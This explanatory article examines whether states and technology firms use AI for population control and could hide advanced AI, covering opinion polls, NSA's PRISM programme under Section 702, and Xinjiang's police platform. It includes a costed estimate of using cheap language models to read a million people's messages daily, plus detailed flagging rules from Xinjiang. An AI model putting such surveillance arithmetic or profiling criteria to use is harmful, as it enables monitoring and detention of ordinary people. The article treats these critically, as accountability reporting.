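# State and tech-company use of AI for population control, and whether powerful AI could be kept secret

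## The claim, its parts and what would count as evidence

Governments have long used card files, informants and opened letters to watch the people they rule, and they now also use software that recognises faces, reads number plates and sorts text. Many people suspect that the practice has gone much further than officials admit, and that states and large technology firms are building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for population control and would deny having it if asked. Population control here means watching, sorting and steering a whole population's behaviour, not limiting births.

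The strongest version of the suspicion is that agencies can collect or buy records about nearly everyone, and that the companies that hold the data and make the models want government contracts and have reason to stay on good terms with the governments that regulate them. States have hidden surveillance from the public before, and one that got well ahead of its rivals in AI would have every reason to keep quiet about it. On this view, the chatbot that anyone can use is probably much weaker than what the agencies run, and an official denial is worthless because officials would issue it whether or not it were true.

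The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, puts forward a version of the claim that doesn't require secret AI. In Ball's scenario, US federal agents buy bulk data to identify the people behind anonymous protest accounts, AI-run personas infiltrate activists' chat groups, and face-recognition systems have the organisers' pictures before the protest begins. Ball presents the scenario as hypothetical, but makes the factual claim that all of the technology already exists and is widely used, so the only obstacles are policy and budgets.

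### Four claims

The suspicion bundles together four claims:

1. States use AI to control populations.
2. Technology companies help them.
3. The parties hide this use or deny it.
4. AI much stronger than the public knows of exists in secret.

Any part of the claim can be true without the others. A police force may openly buy face recognition from a well-known supplier, and the technology may not be very advanced. A laboratory may keep its best model to itself for months and never use it on citizens. So proof that an agency watches people does not prove that it has a secret superintelligence, and the agency may still be watching people even if no one finds a superintelligence.

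Control is also a stronger claim than surveillance. A camera network is evidence that a state watches people, but to show control, an investigator has to show that the watching affects them, for example by changing whom the police stop, who loses a permit, or who decides to stay quiet.

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, but using a trained model takes far less computing power per task. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained but not made available to the public. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Classification is a government's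 formal marking of information as secret, which restricts access to people with official clearance. It can also bind companies that work for a government agency. Companies that aren't bound by it rely on trade-secret law and staff contracts to protect their secrets.

### Who holds the suspicion

Many Americans believe their government monitors citizens. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 adult citizens in June and found that 64% thought the government was monitoring citizens' public social media posts. Half of that group thought it was monitoring their own. Smaller shares thought it was monitoring text messages (54%) and medical records (44%). Most respondents (72%) were very or somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers against political opponents or to suppress dissent. None of the published questions were about secret AI.

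Other polls have asked about AI, though more about worry than belief. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which reports a Morning Consult survey for the think tank ITIF, found that 53% of adults were "very concerned" about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Less than two weeks later, the same pollster got 76% in a survey for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Rocco, *New Poll*, 2026). The wording probably explains much of the gap, since the later question counted anyone concerned that AI tools "could enable" such surveillance. A person can worry about what a tool could do without thinking that anybody has done it. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), registered voters rated technology companies as a bigger danger to the country than the government.

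*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring belief. It had 300 American participants rate ten statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Half of the statements blamed powerful humans and half blamed AI itself. The average was 3.17, somewhat toward disagreement. In a later comparison, Americans scored higher than Chinese participants, which the researchers attributed to greater concern for privacy. However, one statement on the scale is that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly and infringe their privacy. Someone could agree with most of that because of ordinary news reports, and the scale would still count it as conspiracy belief.

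In *Dark Future* (2025), Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues built a longer scale with a section on "Global Control", which includes the idea that a handful of humans will stand behind an AI-controlled world order. They tested it on 788 volunteers in Türkiye with an average age of 25, so the results do not show how common the idea is. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) argued that such theories should be expected because large technology firms have developed most AI, those firms and the government often deploy it, and many people already distrust both.

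The belief in secret government AI seems to spread mostly by word of mouth. In one online forum, a participant wrote that people in the AI field generally think the commercial laboratories have the smartest models, while some acquaintances outside it think the US government probably has better ones in secret. The participant asked what evidence could settle the matter. The person who replied most fully thought a superior government-built model very unlikely, because no state could easily hide the computing power or the spending, or hire enough of the right people. The same person thought that agencies might be ahead in a few narrow military or security uses, and that they quite likely have less restricted versions of the laboratories' models.

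The reply also addressed the best precedent for the suspicion. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States and protects secret government systems, once led the world in cryptography. But it had by far the most money and first pick of the talent, and according to the reply, there is no such advantage in AI. Nobody in the exchange produced a document, though it does help distinguish two ideas that are easy to confuse. A government would need a hidden industry to build something better than the laboratories have, but only an agreement to get private access to something a laboratory built.

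### From collecting data to acting on it

Surveillance of a population has four steps. An agency first collects data by intercepting communications, using cameras, demanding records from companies, or buying it. The data it buys, called commercially available information, is personal data, such as phone locations, that brokers sell to anyone, including governments. The agency then combines records from separate sources into one profile of each person. This step, called data fusion, relies on finding an identifier that two sources share, such as a phone number or a face. Ball gives the example of someone who uses an anonymous X account once to log in to a delivery service, which links the account to a real name and perhaps a home address. Next, the agency analyses the profiles to judge who knows whom and who deserves a closer look. Finally, it acts on those judgements, with anything from a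 targeted message to an arrest.

Some steering happens without any intervention, because people hold back when they think they are being watched. In the YouGov poll, 25% said they had chosen not to post or send something because they worried the US government might be monitoring it.

Machines took over much of the collecting decades ago, and databases made it easier to fuse the data. People kept doing the analysis for longer, because somebody had to read the letter or listen to the tape and understand it. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks from the NSA, recalls that the agency struggled to name successes for its bulk collection when Congress wanted them. After spending billions of dollars, it could point to only one donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball thinks the NSA had more data than it could analyse in time. That may well be right,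 but the NSA would also have had few successes to name if the data contained few plots.

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, shows how many people surveillance could require without AI. Its officers inspected mail, eavesdropped on critics of the regime and secretly broke into their apartments. The BStU, the German authority for the Stasi's records, gives 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, in a population of 16 million. It credits research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, which raised an earlier estimate of 174,000. Together, staff and informers numbered about 280,000, or one for every 57 inhabitants, while full-time staff alone numbered one for every 176. A scholarly history, *The Stasi*, gives a similar combined ratio of about one in fifty adults in any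 year of the 1970s and 1980s. Most informers also had ordinary lives, so the combined ratio overstates the time spent on surveillance.

### What the reading costs now

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the usual rule of thumb, 5,000 tokens make about 3,750 English words, enough for many messages, posts and searches. An agency that wanted a model to read that much every day for each of a million people would need it to process 5 billion tokens a day. On Google Cloud's price list for December 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, costs $0.25 per million input tokens, so a day's reading would cost $1,250, or half that, $625, for customers who can wait for their results. A 100-token note by the model on each person would add $150 at the full rate.

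OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, an older model that the company recommends for summarizing and classifying text, is cheaper still. Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, is one of the most expensive models in Google's current line.

| Reader | Price per million input tokens | Daily cost for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $250 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, delayed results | $0.125 | $625 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1,250 |
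| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $20,000 |
| Human readers | – | about 31,000 full-time workers |

The human figure is based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, a reader would need fifteen minutes for each person watched and could cover 32 people in an eight-hour day. To cover East Germany's 16 million inhabitants, the Stasi would have needed 500,000 full-time readers, more than five times its full-time staff. Flash-Lite would do the same reading for $20,000 a day. Google bills live audio at 25 tokens a second, so processing an hour of phone calls with Flash-Lite would cost about four and a half cents.

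These calculations leave out data collection, storage, data fusion, engineers and the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a hundred each day, the agency would have 10,000 false alarms a day per million people. Somebody would have to check them, unless the agency was willing to act against people who had been wrongly flagged. The agency would then be short of people to check alerts and act on them, rather than people to read the data. But the calculations do not require a frontier model, let alone a secret one. A state could do much of the monitoring of its population with software that any business can rent, so the claim about population control does not depend on the claim about hidden AI.

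### What a secret can cover

An agency or company can hide that a system exists, how capable it is, what its owners use it for, or the terms of the contract behind it. Some of these are much harder to keep secret than others.

A large AI system is hard to hide because suppliers, builders and neighbours all see part of it. Its abilities are easier to hide, since outsiders may know that a laboratory has trained a new model but not what it can do until someone independent tests it. Its use is easier still to hide, because the same search tool can help an officer trace a missing child or draw up a list of protesters, and the two look identical from outside. Evidence of use usually comes from logs, from staff who talk, or from the people the system was used on. Contract terms may fill only a few pages that a handful of lawyers and officials have read, but they can greatly affect what a model is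 used for. An "all lawful purposes" clause, for instance, lets a government use a model for anything the law does not forbid.

It also matters who the secret is kept from. An agency may hide a programme from the public while briefing legislators on it, and a customer may hide its real use of a product from the company that sold it.

A denial can be accurate about one of these things without covering the rest. A company can truthfully say it has no contract for mass surveillance even if a customer uses its product for that purpose. Checking a denial therefore means comparing its exact wording with any documents that exist.

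### When missing evidence counts

People who doubt a secret often point out that nobody has found it. How much this is worth depends on how likely anyone was to find it. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the search = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if the secret is real ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret exists, and a search that never turns up false traces finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting a real secret, the probability falls to about 9%. If it had a 5% chance, the probability falls only to about 49%, so finding nothing is very weak evidence against a secret.

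A secret project to train a frontier model belongs near the high end, because it would need chips, electricity, buildings and scarce specialists, which many outsiders could notice. A clause in a classified contract belongs near the low end. Most cases lie in between, and the 90% and 5% above are only illustrations. Silence also counts as evidence only if somebody has looked, and one year of it counts for less than twenty, though some secrets in cryptography lasted for decades.

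By the same rule, if finding a trace of a hidden programme would make its existence more likely, finding none must make it less likely, even if only slightly. Believers in such programmes therefore can't use the lack of evidence to show how good the cover-up is, as they sometimes do.

If officials would deny a programme whether or not it existed, their denial doesn't change how likely it is to exist. A denial is stronger evidence when lying could be punished, as it can be under oath or in a company's filings to a securities regulator.

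## PRISM and secret access to data held by internet companies

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* revealed PRISM, a programme that had supplied the NSA with emails, chats and files from American internet companies for nearly six years. They published slides from a secret NSA presentation, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied along with many other classified documents. The slides listed nine companies with a start date for each: Microsoft in 2007, Yahoo in 2008, Google, Facebook and PalTalk in 2009, YouTube in 2010, Skype and AOL in 2011, and Apple in 2012.

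The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) is the fullest official account. The board, an independent federal agency with access to classified briefings, traced the programme back to October 2001, when President George W. Bush ordered the NSA to intercept some international communications without warrants. Key members of Congress and the presiding judge of the surveillance court knew about the order. The *New York Times* revealed it to the public in December 2005, and Bush then confirmed it. In January 2007 the government moved the collection under court orders, but within months it found the court's conditions too restrictive and asked Congress for a new law. Congress passed the temporary Protect America Act in August 2007 and replaced it in July 2008 with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance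 Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants.

The legal power behind PRISM was public from the start. The government kept secret the programme's name, the companies that supplied its data, the number of people it targeted and the court's opinions on what the law allowed. A careful reader of the statute in 2008 could have guessed that something like PRISM existed, but not even roughly how many people it covered.

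### How a message reaches the NSA

The process begins each year when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It sets out the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on international terrorism, and the rules for choosing targets and handling any American's messages that the agencies pick up. The court, which normally works in secret, reviews the rules. But as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained, the government doesn't tell the court whom it will target and doesn't have to show probable cause for any target.

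Once the court has approved the certification, officials send a written order to assist, called a directive, to each company whose help they want. The company can challenge the directive before the same court. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it.

An NSA analyst then picks a target, who must be a foreigner outside the United States, and finds a selector, such as an email address or phone number that the target uses. Keywords such as "bomb" and the target's name don't qualify as selectors. According to the NSA (2014), the analyst has to record what intelligence the agency expects to get and why the person seems to be foreign and abroad, and two senior analysts have to approve the request. The *Washington Post* had reported from the leaked material that analysts needed only 51% confidence that a target was foreign. The agency denied using any such threshold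 and said analysts had to resolve conflicting information first.

The FBI passes the selector to the company on the NSA's behalf. In the oversight board's hypothetical example, a suspect named John Target has an email account with an American provider. The provider must keep handing over every message to or from that account until the NSA withdraws the selector. The NSA receives them all, and the CIA and FBI may get copies.

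The NSA also uses upstream collection, in which the companies that run the internet's main cables help it pick out messages in transit. In 2011, PRISM supplied 91% of the internet communications that the agency collected under Section 702, and upstream collection supplied about 26.5 million items. If those items made up the other 9%, PRISM supplied very roughly 270 million that year.

The government estimated that it targeted 89,138 people in 2013. By 2025 the estimate was 349,823, nearly four times as many, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the news site anoni.net. Even the larger number is a tiny fraction of the world's internet users, so PRISM does not monitor a whole population. But the agencies also keep the messages targets send to other people, including Americans. In 2014 the government could not tell the board how many Americans'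 communications it held.

### What the companies denied

*NSA Prism Program Taps In to User Data* (Greenwald and MacAskill, 2013) reported that the NSA had "direct access" to the companies' systems. Several companies immediately denied it. International Business Times' *NSA Directly Monitors Apple, Google And Facebook Servers For Surveillance Purposes* quoted an Apple spokesman who said "We have never heard of PRISM" and denied that Apple gave any government agency direct access to its servers. Google said that it had no "back door" for the government and disclosed user data in accordance with the law. Microsoft and Yahoo said they complied only with specific requests. ABA Journal's *US also collects Internet data* quoted the *Wall Street Journal* as saying that the denials added "a note of confusion" about how the programme might work.

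The first reports of direct access seem to have been wrong, as the companies said. The oversight board later described a process in which the NSA sends a company an address and the company supplies the messages, without the NSA being able to browse its servers.

The denials were still misleading. PRISM was the government's name for the programme, and a company could carry out directives for years without hearing that name. A customer who read Apple's statement would have concluded that Apple wasn't supplying the NSA, but the statement didn't rule that out. The NSA wrote in 2014 that the collection took place "with the knowledge of the service providers". "Specific requests" was also accurate, since each selector belongs to a particular target, but the phrase suggests a single handover approved by a judge. A selector under Section 702 is a standing order for future messages, and no judge has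 reviewed it.

The companies could not have explained any of this, because a directive obliges them to protect the secrecy of the collection. Google's statement came closest to an explanation, since disclosing data "in accordance with the law" includes disclosures under Section 702. When the board reported in 2014, the government had not declassified the names of the companies that received PRISM directives. For most of the nine, the public evidence is still the slides.

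James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had issued a worse denial three months before the leak. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Snowden's documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a different law from the one used for PRISM, and Clapper later apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer. Lying to Congress is a crime, but that did not prevent the false answer, and prosecutors never charged him.

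### Yahoo's secret case

Yahoo was better placed than most companies to know what the government was asking for, because it had fought the government's directives in court. It received them in late 2007 under the Protect America Act and refused to comply, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The Act expired in February 2008, during the case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), which does not name the company, says the surveillance court decided that directives issued before the expiry still bound the company and that the court could still enforce them.

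The court ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed, but the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it didn't comply during the appeal, and Yahoo began handing over data that May. In August the appeals court for surveillance cases ruled for the government.

The public learned of this in stages. The appeals court published a censored opinion in January 2009 that left out Yahoo's name, so its customers had no way of knowing that it had objected and lost. The *New York Times* identified Yahoo in June 2013, a few days after the first PRISM stories. The threat of fines became public only in September 2014, when Yahoo won permission to release about 1,500 pages of the record and its general counsel, Ron Bell, described the case publicly. This was nearly seven years after the first directive.

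Yahoo did not help willingly, and once it lost in court it had little legal choice. It is also hard to blame other companies for not suing, given the risks. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that, as of 2014, no case about Section 702 itself had reached the appeals court.

### Whether it was useful and lawful

Officials defended PRISM, saying that it worked and that all three branches of government supervised it. The oversight board largely agreed. It found that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on Section 702, that this share had risen every year, and that the programme had played a key part in discovering and disrupting specific plots. It also found no evidence of intentional abuse.

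Six months earlier, the board had examined the bulk collection of phone records and rejected similar claims about its value (Common Dreams, 2014), so it did not simply approve whatever the NSA presented. Ball's example of the al-Shabab donation also came from the phone records, so it is not evidence against PRISM.

More recently, the government has said that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to McDaniel's (2026) NPR report, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, credits it with 95% of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats and 53% of that on China. These figures show that the agencies use the data heavily, but not how much they would have learned by other means, such as individual court orders. In 2014 the board recommended that the government develop a proper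 method for measuring the value of its counterterrorism programmes.

The board concluded that the statute clearly authorised PRISM and that the core of the programme was constitutional. But it thought some features came close to being unconstitutional, including the unknown number of Americans' messages collected and the searches of the collection for particular Americans. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that the board had started its analysis too late, after the government had already collected and searched through millions of people's messages. That objection applies more strongly to upstream collection, where the NSA's equipment screens passing traffic, than to PRISM, where the company searches its own records for one account.

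The surveillance court's supervision of upstream collection failed. The NSA's equipment often could not isolate a single email, so it collected the whole bundle of data the email travelled in, which might include messages between people with no connection to the target. The government did not make this clear to the court, so the court misunderstood the collection for more than two years. Government lawyers corrected the record in May 2011. That October, Judge John Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling such data violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA changed its rules and eventually deleted the upstream data it had collected before the change. The ruling stayed secret until officials declassified it in 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

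The court found the problem and forced a change, so its supervision was real. But the court relied on the agency to describe its own equipment accurately, and for over two years that description was wrong.

### Section 702 after its 2026 deadline

Section 702 had an expiry date, and in April 2026 Congress was not ready to renew the law. According to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), Wyden made a deal with the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee that the government would declassify a secret surveillance court opinion within 15 days of a short extension. The law lapsed on 12 June, when the extension ran out without a renewal. The Congressional Research Service could find no published copy of the court's order by 22 June, and according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, there was still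 none in early December.

Collection has continued regardless, because the court approved a new certification in March 2026 and the law keeps existing certifications and directives in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. In June, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

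In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore Section 702. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for speed because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the new Congress writes it (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). A letter from 27 groups opposed the plan (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026), and some of them want a warrant requirement added. By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

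Most of the argument is about what happens to Americans' messages after collection. The FBI can search the stored data for a particular American without a warrant, and the main question is whether reading that person's messages counts as a new search or just a use of messages already collected. Two members of the 2014 board, David Medine and Patricia Wald, thought a court should approve such searches beforehand, since the government had never needed a judge's permission to obtain the messages. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook replied that looking through information the government already holds lawfully is not very intrusive and can reveal links between criminal and intelligence cases.

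The FBI now does far fewer of these searches. It counted 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The count then rose by about a third, to 7,413 in the year to November 2025, which is still 94% below the 2022 figure. The Director of National Intelligence's office described this rise as slight. The Record reported that the FBI did not elaborate on the reason for the rise in a letter to Congress.

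More companies may now have to help, because Congress widened the definition of a communications provider when it renewed Section 702 in 2024. The new definition includes other services with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Supporters wanted the change because the surveillance court had excused an unnamed company from a directive. Opponents fear that the new wording could cover many ordinary businesses, since a landlord or a repair firm may have access to a router. A Senate bill from 2026 would narrow the definition again. The government keeps the recipients of directives secret, so outsiders can't check how it has used the wider definition or whether any AI company has received a directive.

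### AI and the analysts

PRISM predates the language models that could be used to read the data it collects. In September 2026, David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that "volume has always been a problem" and that the agency was looking at using AI to "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected AI to help analysts evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks it can take now. The NSA's deputy director had said shortly before that the agency wanted access to a wide range of models, including those of the frontier developers.

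Imbordino did not say that the agency runs language models on Section 702 data, and was partly describing plans. If it does, the official statistics may not show it, because the FBI's figure counts searches for particular Americans. A model that read all the stored data and flagged whatever looked interesting might never make such a search, even if many of the messages it read were from Americans.

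British agencies have pursued similar plans, with less public detail. In 2023 GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 were lobbying to loosen the safeguards on bulk personal datasets so that they could train AI models on them (Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI*, summarising the *Guardian*'s reporting). These datasets are large collections of records, mostly about people of no intelligence interest. In 2024 Parliament partly agreed, loosening the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

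The campaign group Privacy International tried to find out how the agencies now use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), it concluded that they appear to use AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. It also found that British rules on AI exempt the intelligence agencies from many requirements.

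Privacy International hedges its wording because, as it acknowledges, it had to piece its account together from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements. Its conclusions about what the tools can do are inferences, but plausible ones, since commercial software can do most of those things. The evidence for spending is firmer. The British government put an additional £330 million over four years into a fund for national security technology, and in 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's cloud business had a contract to host data for the intelligence agencies. In 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly that their agencies used AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information in large amounts of data, with help from private companies that they did not name.

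## Police surveillance in Xinjiang and the companies that supplied it

Under PRISM, an NSA analyst chose a target and a company then handed over that person's messages. Police in Xinjiang, a region in the far west of China, first collected data on nearly everyone who lived there, then used software to generate lists of people to investigate. They sent many of the people on those lists to camps.

Xinjiang is home to most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. In July 2009, riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) draws on interviews with three engineers who worked for the Xinjiang government at the time of the riots.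 They described secret meetings in which officials concluded that the police had missed the danger signs because they could not identify the people they considered extremists. The police had plenty of records, but these were in separate databases, so the government set out to combine them with data from banks, railways and phone companies.

Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in a crackdown that began in late 2016. The platform's existence was never entirely secret. In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced at a press conference that it had won a contract for a program to predict terrorism. The program would collate information on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity. But the authorities did not tell residents which behaviour counted as unusual or what would happen to the people flagged.

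### How the platform picks people out

Most of what outsiders know about the platform's workings comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019. The group had obtained the phone app that officers use to communicate with the platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, examined the app's code and rebuilt many of its screens. The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so their findings show the instructions officers received through the app, but not exactly how the central software drew up its lists.

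The platform takes in records from checkpoints, street cameras (some of which recognise faces) and "wifi sniffers" that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. It also draws on records of parcels, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. At some checkpoints, people pass through gates that collect their phones' identifiers, though they may think they are only showing an identity card. Officers enter the rest of the data by hand during home visits, on the street or in the camps. These entries include a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour and religious status. The platform links all of this to the person's national identity number.

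The software then looks for departures from what the authorities consider normal. It can flag people for using more electricity than usual, staying abroad "too long", leaving their registered area without permission or carrying a phone registered to somebody else. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including many virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic, and WhatsApp. It also lists "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door". People can also come under suspicion because a relative has gone abroad or has a new phone number.

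When the platform flags something unusual, it assigns an officer to investigate. At petrol stations in Xinjiang, for example, drivers have had to swipe an identity card before filling up since July 2016, while equipment at the entrance reads the number plate. If the driver is not the car's registered owner, the platform sends an officer an "investigative mission" with the details. The officer finds out why, picks a reason from a drop-down menu and records whether the case looks suspicious enough for further investigation. For unusual electricity use, the choices include new appliances, renovation and "no explanation". The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, which gives them an incentive to take every alert seriously.

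When a checkpoint recognises a person on a list, the app's alert can instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

Human Rights Watch interviewed former residents and changed their names. After several weeks in detention, one of them, Alim, moved around freely for a week, until an alarm went off at the entrance to a shopping mall. The police advised Alim to avoid public places, and after another alarm at a checkpoint, Alim stayed at home for weeks. Inzhu, who lives abroad, said officers found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during a trip to Xinjiang and soon afterwards took him to a camp. Kang writes that in February 2018 the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. An officer made her sign a confession without telling her what she had done, and she too was sent to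 a camp.

Accounts differ on how much AI this involved. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese intelligence documents, called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver isn't the owner, investigate", and thought it less sophisticated than officials advertised. Human Rights Watch's view has better evidence because it is based on the app's code, although the central system may contain more than the app reveals. The platform certainly uses AI for some peripheral tasks, such as recognising faces and number plates.

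### One week in June 2017

In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, or ICIJ, and 17 media partners published the China Cables, a set of leaked documents that included a manual for running the camps and four short bulletins about the platform. One of the bulletins, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), No. 14, covers 19 to 25 June 2017. In those seven days the platform sent officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The bulletin gives the following results:

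| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", the official term for the camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

About 22 people went to the camps for each one the police detained as a criminal suspect. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials thought almost everyone the system flagged deserved detention or internment. The figures support this, because officials had either locked up or not yet managed to lock up about 90% of the people on the list. The bulletin doesn't list anyone as cleared. Even if officials had cleared all 419 people missing from the figures, they would have cleared fewer than 2% of those flagged.

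The software was not nearly accurate enough to justify that. Nureli Abliz, one of the engineers who spoke to Kang, recalled that officers were told "computers cannot lie". Yet leaked emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people whom the software had rated high-risk could go free, and a former police officer found that cameras often misidentified people. The bulletin reports that some flagged people had died and that others were still using their documents. It told local officials to search harder and described people who were difficult to check as "risks within risks", but did not conclude that the list was unreliable.

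The consequences of being flagged also depended on where a person lived. Kashgar, which had about two thirds of the names, sent 11,165 people to camps and reported no criminal detentions. Hotan had a fifth as many names as Kashgar but accounted for 542 of the 706 criminal detentions. Local officials evidently had some discretion over the type of detention, even if they had little over whether to detain someone.

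Another bulletin ordered officials to check almost 2 million users of Zapya, a phone app, for links to terrorist groups. The camp manual, from November 2017, requires guard posts, double locks on dormitory doors and a stay of at least a year. It also includes instructions for staff on keeping the camps secret.

Mulvenon and several linguists examined the documents for ICIJ. He judged them "very authentic" and said they matched every template he had seen for classified Chinese papers. Mulvenon worked for a contractor to US government agencies, and a skilled forger could copy a template, so his opinion alone is not enough to show that the documents are genuine. Their agreement with evidence from other sources is a stronger reason to believe them. Human Rights Watch had published its analysis of the app six months before the leak. Kang and colleagues later obtained a copy of the software that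 analysed the data, along with thousands of emails from the company that made it, and interviewed 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang.

### The Chinese government's account

China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said Xinjiang had no "so-called 'detention camps'", only vocational training centres for preventing terrorism, and that trainees were free and could go home regularly. The embassy also said thousands of terrorist incidents had occurred between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since the measures began. In 2025 the Xinjiang government told Kang it used surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respected citizens' privacy and did not target any ethnic group. It added that Western countries use the same technology and called the United States "a true surveillance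 state".

The government at first tried to hide the camps' existence. From late 2017, journalists and researchers found them through satellite images, procurement records and witnesses. In October 2018 the region's governor, Shohrat Zakir, acknowledged a system of "professional vocational training institutions". The outright secrecy had lasted less than two years. After that, much of the official denial concerned what to call the camps and how people lived in them.

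The violence that the government cites was real, and attacks may well have become rarer, though outsiders can't easily check because the authorities tightly control information about violence in the region. But preventing terrorism doesn't explain much of what the platform flags. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" on only one form in the app's code, and most of the flagged behaviour has no clear connection to terrorism. The embassy's claim that trainees are free also contradicts the manual, under which they can leave only for "illness and other special circumstances".

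The evidence on ethnicity is more mixed. Most of the app's rules could apply to anyone, but Kang reports that administrators in Xinjiang also rated people on 100-point scales and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur.

### Chinese and American suppliers

Procurement notices name a CETC subsidiary as the platform's supplier, and another company that CETC owned developed the app. Neither CETC nor the app's developer answered Human Rights Watch's questions. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face recognition from Megvii, a large Chinese AI firm. It corrected the report after Megvii objected that nobody had ever actively used the account named in the code and the researchers confirmed that the code didn't work.

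The emails that Kang obtained came from Landasoft, a company in Shanghai. Landasoft had sold Chinese police i2, an intelligence-analysis program that IBM had acquired in 2011. It then made its own version and signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in late 2015. "The platform is developed based on i2," one of its project managers wrote. According to Kang, Landasoft's software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. This fits the procurement notices if CETC held the main contract and Landasoft supplied the analysis software, but it is unclear how they divided the work.

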